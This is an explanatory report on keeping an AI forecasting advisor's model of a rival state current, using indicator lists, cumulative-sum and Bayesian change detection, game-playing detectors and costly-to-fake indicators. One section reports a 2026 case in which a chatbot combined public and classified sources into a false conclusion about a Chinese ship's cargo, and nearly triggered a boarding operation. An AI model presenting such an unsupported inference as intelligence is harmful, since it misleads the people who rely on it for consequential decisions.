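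An indicator list is for questions that stay open for months. It depends on the other techniques, because someone first has to work out which explanations to track and what each would look like if it were true. A group with one afternoon could check the assumptions, run a short premortem and turn the most worrying results into five or six indicators with probabilities. It could skip the ACH matrix without losing much.

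### Questioning a language model

A user can ask a language model to list its assumptions, but the list is only a starting point because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its 10% forecast. It is more reliable to change the question and see how the forecast changes.

The simplest method is to ask the AI the same questions, in the same words, every week or month. What does the neighbor's government want from the border? What would make it use force? What should we see in the next 30 days if its restraint has ended? Users save the answers with the date, the version of the AI model and the documents it received. They should ask each question several times in separate sessions, because answers vary by chance. Changing the AI model can also change the answers, so it helps to give the new version the old questions and documents before trusting a comparison.

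Reversed premises are a more direct test. The user asks for the forecast three times: once with no premise, once on the premise that the neighbor still wants to avoid a fight, and once on the premise that it no longer does. Suppose the answers are 10%, 8% and 50%. If they fit together, the model must be giving some probability *p* to the end of restraint, such that

10 = 8 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p*

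This gives *p* = 2/42, or about 5%. The user can now see the hidden assumption, a 95% chance that the old restraint still holds, and ask what evidence supports it. If all three answers were 10%, the premise would not be affecting the model's answers, which would be a different reason for concern. The calculation requires consistent answers, which Gemini did not always give in the Iran study.

The user can also replace the countries' names with "State A" and "State B" and remove place names and other obvious clues. A different forecast does not prove that the original was wrong, because a country's name carries real information about its history. Adding a new fact to both versions, such as a call-up of reservists, is a more useful test. If the anonymous forecast then rises from 10% to 25% and the named one stays at 10%, the model is probably relying on the country's reputation and giving the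 new fact too little weight.

There is little evidence on how well any of these methods would reveal an outdated adversary model. In Nemkova's experiment, two older models forecast largely by country, which is a reason to try removing names, but the experiment did not include a version without them. The Iran study's repeated question about how the war would end resembles a standing question, but the researchers did not use the answers to look for hidden assumptions. The closest precedent for reversing premises is the Defense Intelligence Agency's advice to turn an issue "on its head", which was meant for human analysts. All three methods take little enough effort to be worth using anyway. An odd result would be a reason to investigate, though a normal result would be only weak evidence that the model still fits.

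### Who reviews the model, and when

People who use a forecast every day are poorly suited to review it. The Army manual says analysts cannot effectively check their own assumptions. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns that someone who has long covered the same subject may miss the significance of small changes. The reviewer should therefore be someone who neither built the adversary model nor has to defend its forecasts.

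Outsiders can also have difficulty challenging a model. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, by a former member of the red team at US Central Command, reports that commanders and planners struggled with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognized it as valid. Planners with tight deadlines preferred whatever was most plausible and least contentious. Israel's red teams in 2023 had the opposite problem and challenged too little, despite being separate offices.

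Some of this is easier to settle before a dispute arises. The patrolling state could name a reviewer and a deputy, give them access to the patrol logs and the advisor's saved answers, and let them mark the forecast as doubtful without the planners' permission. The reviewer would have to decide in writing within a fixed time, even if the decision was to change nothing.

The timetable should call for reviews both on fixed dates and after certain events. A review every three months catches slow changes that never set off an indicator. But the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* notes that nonstate adversaries can change faster than the people who monitor them, and states can change quickly too. A new leader, a new weapon, a change in the patrols or an agreed combination of indicators should therefore prompt an immediate review. Between reviews, software can check the patrol record for a statistical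 break.

### How the preparation fails

The most common weakness is probably an indicator that fits every explanation. Heuer illustrates this with an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein was worthless as evidence because he might announce either intention and do the opposite. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were useful because they were more likely if Iraq was planning something. Lists of indicators tend to fill up with hostile speeches and military exercises because these are easy to observe. Requiring analysts to estimate how likely each indicator is if the opponent's policy has changed, and how likely it is if the policy has not, exposes the problem quickly. An indicator should be dropped if nobody can defend a difference between the two estimates.

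An indicator that doesn't help distinguish between the listed explanations should go into a separate file, because it may become useful when the list changes. Military exercises may not help distinguish tolerance from attack, but they could become informative once somebody suggests that the neighbor's army is preparing a coup at home.

People can also move a threshold after the event. Suppose the group agreed that a call-up of 2,000 reservists would prompt a review. The neighbor calls up 2,300, and somebody points out that 400 of them are cooks and drivers. The objection may be good, but nobody raised it when the group set the threshold, and people can find some objection to almost any observation. A strict group would hold the review anyway and exclude cooks and drivers only from later counts. An exception is sometimes justified, for example if the reservists are plainly there to fight a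 flood. The group should then record the reason and add floods to the list of innocent causes, so that it can estimate how often they occur.

A list of indicators built from the last war can pass every other check and still fail. If the neighbor last attacked with infantry and trucks, the list will be full of troop trains, bridging equipment and field hospitals. If it now plans to use drones launched from pickup trucks, it may set off none of these indicators, and the reviewer will report month after month that there are no signs of an attack. The Army manual warns that the assumptions behind indicators may be outdated or too narrow. One remedy is to work backwards from several kinds of attack, including at least one that the neighbor has never tried. A premortem is a good source of such scenarios.

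The opponent may also learn what is on the list. Heuer suggests noting beside each item how easily the opponent could conceal or fake it, and whether they have a reason to. Moving fuel at night is easy. Calling up thousands of reservists in secret is much harder, but an opponent can easily call them up for a false alarm, as Egypt did in 1973.

Finally, a group can complete the paperwork without exposing its reasoning. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reports on a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the others, but some of them still did not make their key assumptions and the logic behind the techniques clear. A reviewer can test for this by giving the file to someone who has never worked on the border and asking what would have to happen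 for the 10% forecast to be withdrawn. If that person cannot answer from the file, the group has not finished the preparation.

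## Monitoring behavior for a statistical break

Indicator lists depend on someone having thought of the right events to watch for. Software can also track how the neighbor responds to each routine patrol and test whether the advisor's forecasts still fit. The test needs only the probability the advisor gave before each patrol and a record of what happened.

### Measuring surprise

The surprise of an observation is its log score with the sign reversed. If the forecast probability of a forceful response is 10%, the surprise is 0.11 for a calm patrol and 2.30 for a forceful response.

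Suppose the neighbor responds to the next five patrols calmly, forcefully, calmly, forcefully and forcefully. The surprise from these responses totals 7.1. This total is hard to interpret alone, because any forecast short of certainty produces some surprise even when it is right. A sound 10% forecast should produce an average of about 0.33 per patrol, or about 1.6 over five patrols. The observed total is 5.5 higher.

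An alarm set to go off at a fixed total surprise would eventually go off for every model, because the total never falls. It would also penalize an advisor for having an unpredictable opponent, since a sound 50% forecast produces an average surprise of 0.69 per patrol, more than twice that of a sound 10% forecast. The monitor should therefore track only the difference between the observed surprise and the surprise expected if the forecasts are sound.

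The difference can also be negative. If 44 patrols in a row are calm, total surprise is 4.6, but a sound 10% forecast would have produced about 14. If nothing has changed, the chance of such a long calm is less than 1%. The neighbor may have lost interest in the land, or it may be keeping the border quiet for a reason. People on the patrols are unlikely to report a quiet year as an anomaly, so it helps if software flags it.

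However, measuring surprise misses some changes. Under a 50% forecast, calm and force are equally surprising, so the total surprise always equals the expected total, even if the neighbor starts using force every time. To catch that change, the monitor needs a rival model of what the new behavior would look like.

### The cumulative sum test

The standard method comes from factory quality control. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. That rule is easy to apply but slow to catch small changes, because it uses only the latest measurement. The statistician E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now known as the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM.

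Suppose first that we knew any change came just before a particular patrol. We could then calculate the likelihood ratio of the rival model to the current model for each patrol from that one on, and multiply the ratios. Adding their logarithms is equivalent and more convenient. A positive sum favors the rival model, and a negative sum favors the current one.

In practice nobody knows the date, so the test considers every possible starting patrol and keeps the largest sum. This takes much less work than it seems to. If the sum so far is negative, including those patrols can only weaken the case for a later change, so the test drops them and starts again from zero. The whole procedure reduces to one line:

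new total = max(0, old total + ln(probability under the rival ÷ probability under the current model))

Let the rival model be that the neighbor now uses force against 40% of patrols. A forceful response adds ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. A calm patrol subtracts 0.41, because ln(0.6/0.9) is −0.41. The five patrols then give these totals:

| Patrol | Response | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | −0.41 | 0 |
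| 2 | Forceful | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Calm | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Forceful | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 5 | Forceful | +1.39 | 3.75 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds at the fifth patrol. Without the reset, the total would have been −0.41 after the first patrol, and a long calm spell would have pushed it so low that a real change might take months to trigger the alarm.

#### Choosing the threshold

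If nothing has changed, the average number of patrols before a false alarm is at least *e* raised to the power of the threshold, for any pair of models. A threshold of 3 therefore guarantees an average of only about 20 patrols, although the actual average for the 10% and 40% models is about 190. The lower bound is still useful when the models are too complicated to calculate the exact average.

Detection delay depends on how fast the total climbs after a real change. If force now follows 40% of patrols, the average gain per patrol is

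0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Dividing the threshold by it gives the typical delay, which is about 10 patrols for a threshold of 3. To guarantee at least 100 patrols between false alarms, the patrolling state would raise the threshold to ln(100), or about 4.6, which would increase the typical delay to about 15 patrols.

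Each doubling of the guarantee therefore adds only about two patrols of delay, and no other method does much better. Halme and Koivunen cite a proof that, among tests with the same average time between false alarms, the cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case delay. The proof assumes independent observations and correct models, and a border dispute is unlikely to fully meet either condition.

The usual calculation treats each extra patrol of delay as equally bad. Halme and Koivunen describe a variant for cases where harm compounds, such as when each week of complacency lets the neighbor dig in further. It adds a small constant to the total at every step, so the total climbs faster after a change, but the threshold has to be higher to keep the same protection against false alarms.

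#### A poorly chosen rival

The test is good at detecting the change it was designed for, but less good at detecting smaller ones. If the neighbor doubles its use of force to 20% of patrols instead of quadrupling it, the total tends to fall, because the average step is positive only when the rate of force exceeds about 23%. With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes after an average of about 34 patrols, and only because forceful responses sometimes cluster by chance.

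An opponent who knew the rule could use force more often without being detected. If the neighbor used force against exactly every fifth patrol, it would double its old rate, but the total would never exceed 1.39 because the four calm patrols in between would bring it back to zero. Analysts should therefore keep the threshold and the rival model secret, and occasionally check the plain rate of force over a long period.

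A closer rival model helps detect small changes, but detection is still slow. If the rival model assumes a rate of 20%, the average gain after a change to that rate is only 0.044 per patrol. A test that guarantees 100 patrols between false alarms would then typically take about 100 patrols to detect the change, or about two years for a state that sends one patrol a week.

#### Forecasts that vary

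An AI advisor would normally vary its forecast with the situation. It might give a 30% chance of force, rather than 10%, when a patrol is large, and a forceful response is then weaker evidence of a new policy. One way to account for this is to set the rival forecast's odds at a fixed multiple of the advisor's. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds of force by six, and the same multiple raises a 30% forecast to 72%. A forceful response to a large patrol then adds ln(0.72/0.30), or 0.88, instead of the 1.39 added when the forecast is 10%.

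This also prevents one kind of false alarm. If the patrolling state starts sending larger patrols, the neighbor will respond with more force, but the total will not tend to climb as long as the advisor has correctly learned that reaction.

Developers can easily spoil the test by updating the advisor while the test is running. An advisor that retrains on each new incident will gradually raise its forecast of a forceful response from 10% toward 40%, so each forceful response will look less surprising than the one before. The forecasts may be improving, but the monitor will no longer show that the neighbor has departed from its old pattern. The simplest remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the advisor and test the neighbor's behavior against that copy's forecasts.

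A government that watches several borders at once gets more false alarms. Halme and Koivunen list this among the main difficulties of large monitoring systems. Another is deciding which streams to observe when there are too few sensors for all of them, as can happen when users share a satellite.

### Putting a probability on the change

Few commanders would know how to interpret a cumulative sum of 3.75. Bayesian change-point detection instead gives the probability that the change has already happened, which is easier to understand. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the basic version in the 1960s.

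The analyst also has to supply *r*, the chance that the neighbor changes its policy between one patrol and the next. After each patrol, the software updates *p*, the probability that the policy has changed, in two steps. It first raises *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* to allow for a change since the last patrol. It then multiplies the odds of a change by the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for a forceful response and 2/3 for a calm one.

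Suppose *r* is 1% and the analyst is sure the old policy was in force when monitoring began. The probabilities of a change after the same five patrols are 0.7%, 6%, 5%, 20% and 51%, so the evidence that set off the cumulative sum alarm has made a change about as likely as not. If *r* is 0.1%, the final probability is only 9%.

Few people could say from experience whether a government changes its border policy once in 100 patrols or once in 1,000. Having to assume a rate is a weakness of the method, but at least the assumption is explicit. The cumulative sum doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't give a probability.

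If the monitor sounds an alarm when *p* reaches 90%, the chance that the alarm comes before any change is at most 10%, provided that *r* and both models are right. In the border case, reaching 90% would take two more forceful responses in a row.

Halme and Koivunen compared the methods in a simulation, with each set to average 1,000 observations between false alarms. The cumulative sum detected the change fastest when it came at the start of monitoring, which was the worst case. The Bayesian tests were faster when the change came later. The differences are modest, and an organization is likely to gain more from choosing a good rival model than from choosing between the two methods.

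### Opponents that switch strategies in games

Researchers who build game-playing software face the same problem on a smaller scale. Their agents learn to beat an opponent, which then changes its strategy without notice. The researchers control when the switch happens, so they can measure detection delay directly, which historians of real crises can rarely do.

*Detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) presents DriftER, an algorithm that learns a model of the opponent and uses it to predict what will happen next. DriftER marks each prediction right or wrong and keeps a confidence interval around the error rate. If the error rate rises for several steps, it discards the model and learns a new one. The researchers proved that DriftER detects switches with high probability and tested it in simple two-player games and in Power TAC, a simulated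 electricity market.

Counting errors is easy to explain to users, but it ignores how much probability the model assigned to each prediction. DriftER treats a wrong prediction the same way whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, while a surprise score distinguishes the two. DriftER is also limited, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), by its assumption that the opponent will keep to one strategy while the software learns it.

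*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents OPS-DeMo, which starts with a library of strategies that the other player might be using and keeps a running error for each. After every action, the software adds one minus the action's probability under that strategy, then subtracts an allowance based largely on the error expected if the other player were following it. The running error cannot fall below zero. This method is very close to a cumulative sum, and it likewise compares actual surprise with expected surprise.

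With typical settings, a forceful response on the border would add 0.69 to the running error of the 10% policy, and a calm patrol would subtract 0.11. When the assumed strategy's error reaches a threshold, OPS-DeMo switches to whichever strategy in the library has the lowest error.

Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10 × 10 grid where two predators try to catch two prey. One predator periodically switched which prey it chased, and the other had to work out the current target from its partner's movements. OPS-DeMo earned 49.6% more reward on average than software trained with a standard learning method that did not explicitly track the other predator's strategy. The result is encouraging, but the predator being modeled was a hunting partner with only two possible strategies, both known in advance, and it had no reason to hide its choice. The researchers left unforeseen strategies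 to future work.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes Bayes-ToMoP, a program for playing against more cunning opponents. It has a library of known strategies and a probability for each, which it updates from the results of games. It also estimates what the opponent believes about it, which matters when the opponent is trying to predict the program's next move in the same way.

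In a small soccer game with six known strategies, Bayes-ToMoP won 99.8% of games against an opponent that reasoned about it. An older Bayesian method that doesn't model the opponent's beliefs won only 49.8%. Against an opponent that switched strategies at random, the older method detected switches faster and won slightly more often, 99.4% to 98.2%. Modeling the opponent's beliefs therefore makes performance slightly worse when the opponent doesn't reason about the agent.

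Bayes-ToMoP can also detect a strategy that is not in its library. If its recent win rate falls below a threshold, it treats the opponent's strategy as new and starts learning it. This serves the same purpose as the "something else" row in a list of explanations. But it works only because an opponent with a new strategy soon starts winning games. On the border, the patrolling state might count every quiet week as a win until the neighbor seized the ridge. Yang and colleagues also assume that the opponent will not change strategy again while the software is learning.

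### Detectors from 2026

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a test that users can check after every observation without raising the risk of a false alarm. This would solve the problem of the analyst who keeps looking until something seems unusual. The test works like a series of bets against the current model. A gambler starts with a stake of one unit, and each observation multiplies the stake by the likelihood ratio. If the current model is right, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.

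On the border, a forceful response multiplies the stake by 4 and a calm patrol multiplies it by 2/3. After the five patrols, the gambler has 28 units, so the test rejects the 10% model.

The gambler doesn't need to know the new rate of force. They can divide the first unit equally among several rival rates and add up the results. With rival rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the combined stake after five patrols is about 26 units, which is still above 20, so not knowing the right rate makes little difference here.

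Because this version has no reset, it is slow to detect a change in an opponent that has behaved normally for years. After 100 patrols under the old policy, the stake has typically shrunk so much that the test needs more than 80 patrols under the new policy to recover. The test suits a question with a natural starting date, such as whether a new government is following its predecessor's policy. The cumulative sum is better for open-ended monitoring.

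Gauthier and colleagues tried the method on small grid games. Detection time was inversely proportional to the square of the deviation, so a change half as large took about four times as long to detect. This held even when the software was not given the size of the deviation. But the test requires the exact baseline policy, and the border advisor has only an estimate from 200 patrols.

The paper also offers a test of whether a player keeps passing up moves that would have given it a higher payoff. This test does not require the baseline policy, and in principle it could reveal a change of aims. If the neighbor repeatedly sacrifices trade that the advisor thinks it values, the advisor is probably wrong about what the neighbor values. But the test requires knowing the payoffs, which in international politics are usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

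A detector can also be fast without being informative. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two cooperating agents for about 40,000 episodes and changed the goal halfway through. Their detectors watched the agents' rewards for signs of the change. The averages over three runs were as follows:

| Detector | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
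|---|---|---|
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of smoothed rewards | 251 | 11 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (one run in three) | 0 |

The first detector had the shortest delay, but it also gave 298 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67. An alarm that sounded at random that often would have "detected" the change at least as quickly. The second detector gave a false alarm about once in 1,900 episodes, so its alarm after a delay of 251 was probably a real detection. A published delay is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, so anyone buying warning software should ask for both.

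In another test, the researchers altered the colors of the landmarks that the agents used to communicate. The agents' average reward barely changed at first, but the steadier detector raised an alarm after about 262 episodes. An organization that monitors only its own success could easily miss the early stage of a change like this.

### Opponents that do not hold still

All these methods need some stability. The cumulative sum needs enough patrols under the old policy to estimate the 10%, and enough under the new one for the total to reach the threshold. The game detectors need either time to learn between strategy changes or a library that already contains the next strategy.

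*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) tested an agent against opponents that switched behavior every 50 to 500 episodes. The agent detected switches less accurately when they came quickly. By the time it had recognized a change and adjusted, the opponent might have changed again. Against such an opponent, it may be better to treat the switching itself as the pattern and forecast how often it happens.

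Collecting more data can make matters worse if nobody detects that the adversary's behavior has changed. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) reports a simulated poker experiment in which the opponent abandoned an exploitable habit halfway through. The software pooled its data from before and after the change. As the data grew, its estimate of its own performance kept rising while its real value against the current opponent fell, and the gap between them widened from 0.38 to 0.51. An advisor's average accuracy over its whole record can mislead users in the same way.

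Sometimes the opponent changes because it is learning from the test. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) considers a player who can test a strategy only by using it, which also reveals it to the opponent. Past wins can then overstate the chance of winning next time. The proposed procedure eventually stops testing and either selects a strategy or abstains. Few planning systems allow for abstention, but a patrolling state that keeps repeating a show of force to see whether it still deters a neighbor should want to know when past successes no longer predict future ones.

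### Filtering a language model's judgment

The tests so far need observations that software can count. Much of the evidence about a rival government consists of speeches, news reports and diplomatic messages, for which nobody can write down a likelihood. A language model can read these and estimate how probable each regime is, but its estimates may jump from day to day or be too confident.

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a filter for such answers. People define a fixed set of regimes and the probability of switching from each one to another. Each day, the filter adjusts yesterday's probabilities to allow for a possible switch. It then takes the language model's own probability for each regime, weakens it by raising it to a power between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the adjusted probability for that regime, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The power sets how much the language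 model's answers count, from not at all at 0 to full weight at 1.

Suppose the filter gives the neighbor's new policy a 5% chance and the language model gives it 60%. Raising the model's odds of 1.5 to the power of one half reduces them to about 1.22. Multiplying the filter's odds by 1.22 raises its estimate to 6%, so a single alarming answer changes little. The filter also records how spread out the probabilities are and how far they moved since the day before, and a large change can prompt a human review.

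The filter treats each answer from the language model as fresh evidence, a flaw that matters more for intelligence than for many other uses. If the model outputs 60% ten days in a row, the estimate climbs from 5% to about 29%, ignoring any regime switch between days, even though all ten answers might rest on the same newspaper article. A safer version would use the probability of each day's new evidence under each regime, and would leave the estimate unchanged on days without any.

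Dixon tested the method on American financial markets, not on an adversary. The data were daily prices of five large companies and a stock market fund from 2021 to 2025. The four regimes ranged from "risk-on" to "crisis". The filter rated a neutral market the most likely regime on 84% of days. It gave more weight to the stressed regimes during the tariff turmoil of March and April 2025 and during the fighting between Israel and Iran that June.

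These movements are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the filter works. Nobody knows the market's true regime, so Dixon used rough labels based on earlier and later prices. The paper defines a calibration score, but its results tables do not report it. The language model's training data may also have included what happened in April 2025. And although investors react to one another, a calm month in the stock market as a whole is not a deliberate attempt to mislead an analyst, as an adversary's calm might be.

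### Rare events and corrupted data

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that no such technology will end strategic surprise, for several reasons. Governments often lack the data they need about closed states such as North Korea, and legal limits and secrecy rules prevent them from using some of the data they do have. Adversaries plant false information, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Synthetic data, which software generates to fill gaps, imitates the past. Governments are also harder to forecast than the weather because they react to each other's moves.

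Brenner's main example is Cuba in 1962. For 38 days, no American U-2 spy planes flew over the island because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

This objection to forecasting wars directly is hard to answer. Even the generous border test, in which each forceful response is four times as likely under the rival model, needs at least three such responses to cross a threshold of 3, so a detector that counted only wars would need three wars. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), a longer treatment in the journal *International Security*, Brenner still expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, which leaves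 room for a monitor with a more modest aim.

A change of policy may show up in things that happen every week before it shows up in a decisive event, so a monitor doesn't have to wait for one. On the border, it could track how closely the neighbor shadows each patrol, how long it takes to send a protest note, how often its drones cross, and whether its officers still answer the telephone. Each is a weak sign of what the government intends, but a year of these signs together may contain more information than a century of wars.

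The frequency of observations also determines whether a warning comes in time, because detection delay is measured in observations, not days. A delay of 15 observations is more than three months if the monitor tracks weekly patrols, but about two weeks if it uses an equally informative daily measure. President Sadat decided on a limited war almost a year before Egypt attacked in 1973, so even a slow monitor could have been fast enough if the decision had changed something it could count.

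The reply is weakest on that condition. Egypt's call-ups in 1973 would have been almost useless to a monitor, and Hamas's restraint in 2022 and 2023 would have made an attack look less likely. Hamas's drone flights near the Gaza fence might have been more informative, but only if they were rarer in years without an attack. A designer who picks the measure after the attack can always find one that would have worked.

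An opponent can also easily fake frequent behavior, since sending protest notes on time takes almost no effort. Measures that would be expensive to fake for long, such as how many reservists are away from their civilian jobs, are usually harder to observe.

The link between small incidents and large decisions can also be out of date. If the government now plans to use drones under a separate command, its infantry may keep shadowing patrols politely up to the last day. The opposite error is also possible, since a new local commander may be rough with patrols while the government wants no war. An alarm would then be right about the behavior but would not show what the government had decided, which is one reason that interpreting it is a separate task.

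When there is no observation, the software should leave the cumulative sum unchanged and warn users that it has stopped receiving data. If a clerk enters lost patrol reports as "calm", each one lowers the sum by 0.41, so a broken radio can make a neighbor look peaceful. During the 38 days without flights over Cuba, the software would have added nothing to the sum, but it could have displayed the time since the last flight.

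Even with perfect data, a statistical monitor can detect only a change that lasts long enough to leave a record. If the neighbor's leaders decide on Monday to seize the ridge on Thursday, there may be no patrols in between to record. A leader who acts on impulse, or who has told nobody, may not leave a record either.

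## Interpreting an alarm and adjusting the forecast

When a monitor raises an alarm, somebody has to find out why. The neighbor may have changed its policy, or a clerk may have entered one incident twice. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, and there is no point in debating a government's motives for something that never happened. A reviewer can take the possible causes in this order:

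1. Faulty input: the events in the record did not happen as described.
2. Chance: they happened, but the old pattern produces such runs now and then.
3. Changed conditions: the monitor is now observing a different kind of event.
4. Deception: the opponent is staging what the monitor can see.
5. New tactics: the opponent is pursuing its old aims in a new way.
6. New aims or new leaders.

### Faulty input

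In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. If the intelligence report had been true, it would have been a reason to rethink what risks China was willing to take.

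Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

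To prevent this, somebody needed to check the claim against the intelligence behind it, not forecast Chinese behavior better. The familiar format made that check seem less necessary. The mix of sources may also have looked like corroboration, although the conclusion was a single inference by one chatbot. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

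Input can also go wrong when an adversary corrupts training data or feeds false signals to sensors, or when records are out of date (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). A false sensor signal is a kind of deception, but it belongs in this first check because the reported event did not happen.

To distinguish faulty input from chance, the reviewer checks the original records and looks for an independent second source. In the border example, the reviewer could telephone the patrol leaders. Suppose the last two forceful responses in the record turn out to be one incident entered twice. Removing the duplicate lowers the cumulative sum from 3.75 to 2.37, below the threshold of 3, so there should have been no alarm.

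### Chance and changed conditions

If the records are sound, the reviewer asks how often the monitor would raise such an alarm across all the borders it covers if the adversary's behavior had not changed. New observations help most at this stage because a real change usually persists, whereas the old rate returns after a chance cluster.

In one real case, Taiwan detected no Chinese military flights nearby for seven days from February 27, 2026. *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* (The Strategist, 2026) calls this the longest halt since Taiwan began publishing the figures in 2020. Two aircraft appeared on March 6, and then the flights stopped again. In a report carried by ABC 17 News, an analyst called the lull "a very significant change in the pattern" after years of rising numbers. Chance was a poor explanation for the gap, since six years of daily data contained no other as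 long.

An alarm can also occur when the opponent follows its old rule under new conditions. Suppose the neighbor has always used force against 5% of small patrols and 30% of large ones. When one patrol in five was large, the overall rate was 10%. If half the patrols are now large, it rises to 17.5%, although the neighbor treats each kind of patrol as before. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the current and earlier rates separately for large and small patrols. If the rate has risen within each group, patrol size does not explain the alarm.

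Weather is another changed condition. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, attributes a lull in Chinese flights from October 21 to 24, 2026 to a typhoon. The lull in March was harder to explain. China's main annual political meetings ran from March 4 to 11, but in the newsletter post *The PLA has stopped flying aircraft close to Taiwan*, chinadrew doubted that they were the cause because flights had not fallen much in the month before earlier meetings. The post also links to an analysis by the research center CSIS that found consistent drops during the meetings. Together, these observations suggest that the meetings could explain a quiet week in March but not a lull that began in February.

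### Deception as a loss of information

An opponent can destroy the value of a warning sign without hiding anything, by repeating the activity so often that it becomes normal.

Suppose the neighbor attacks in 1% of months, and that its army exercises near the border before 90% of attacks. The value of seeing an exercise then depends on how often the army exercises when it has no plan to attack:

| Exercises in months without an attack | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after seeing an exercise |
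|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 15% |
| 30% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% |

In the last row, an observer learns nothing from seeing an exercise. This can happen even when the observer believes nothing false about the exercise and suspects the opponent of bad faith throughout. Egypt's repeated call-ups in 1973 had this effect.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, sees the same danger around Taiwan. In Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025), he says one Chinese brigade took part in a summer exercise in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024. The Taipei Times (2025) quotes him saying that the "fig leaf of an exercise" could soon hide the warning of an attack on any given day.

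Paparo also said AI would be very effective at finding such a warning. That is possible only if some observation still differs between an exercise and an attack. AI could search for smaller differences, such as which units draw live ammunition, but these would need to be checked against past exercises.

If no difference can be found in time, the defender must prepare for less warning. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) reports that Taiwanese officials expect less time to respond because Chinese air and naval operations around the island are now constant. According to Semafor's *Taiwan announces combat drill*, Taiwan's drill simulated a Chinese exercise that suddenly becomes an attack.

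### Indicators that are costly to fake

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A government can send a signal, such as a protest note, whether or not it is true. Indices are hard to manipulate because they are tied to the government's capabilities or intentions.

The best indicators are actions that would be wasteful only for an opponent whose intentions differ from those it is displaying. Moving civilians out of border villages during the harvest would be a strong sign of war, because a government that expected peace would lose the crop for nothing. High cost alone does not make an indicator reliable, since an army that isn't planning a war still gets useful training from a large, expensive exercise.

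Deceivers more often want to look peaceful, so it is more useful to look for things an attacker could not do without hampering its own attack. Suppose the neighbor keeps its bridging equipment in a depot 300 kilometers from the river its army must cross to attack. If satellite images show the equipment there in 90% of ordinary weeks but only 10% of weeks before an attack, seeing it there divides the odds of an attack by nine. The neighbor could leave the equipment there to deceive observers, but then its army could not cross the river. The indicator fails if the army buys a second set of bridges or plans to attack with drones.

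Deception tends to leave a gap between behavior that is easy to fake and behavior that is hard to fake. If diplomatic notes stay polite while reservists are kept on duty, the reviewer should suspect that the politeness is staged. If both kinds of behavior have changed in the same direction, new tactics or new aims become more likely. Indicators are especially useful for this comparison as long as the opponent does not know about them.

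### New tactics or new aims

An opponent that has only changed its tactics usually keeps up the pressure by other means. During the March lull around Taiwan, the Chinese navy kept operating. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, reports that China's flights near the island in the first half of 2026 fell by more than half from a year earlier, to 1,334, while its coastguard patrols increased. Taiwan's government found in its annual review of the Chinese threat that Beijing was tightening its control of the surrounding air and sea, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026). An advisor that counted only flights would have concluded instead that China was easing off.

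A change of aims should show up more widely, including in trade, diplomacy and places far from the dispute. If the neighbor has given up its claim to the land, it may also stop printing the claim on its maps. A change of leaders happens on a specific date, and its effects should appear in most of what the new leader controls.

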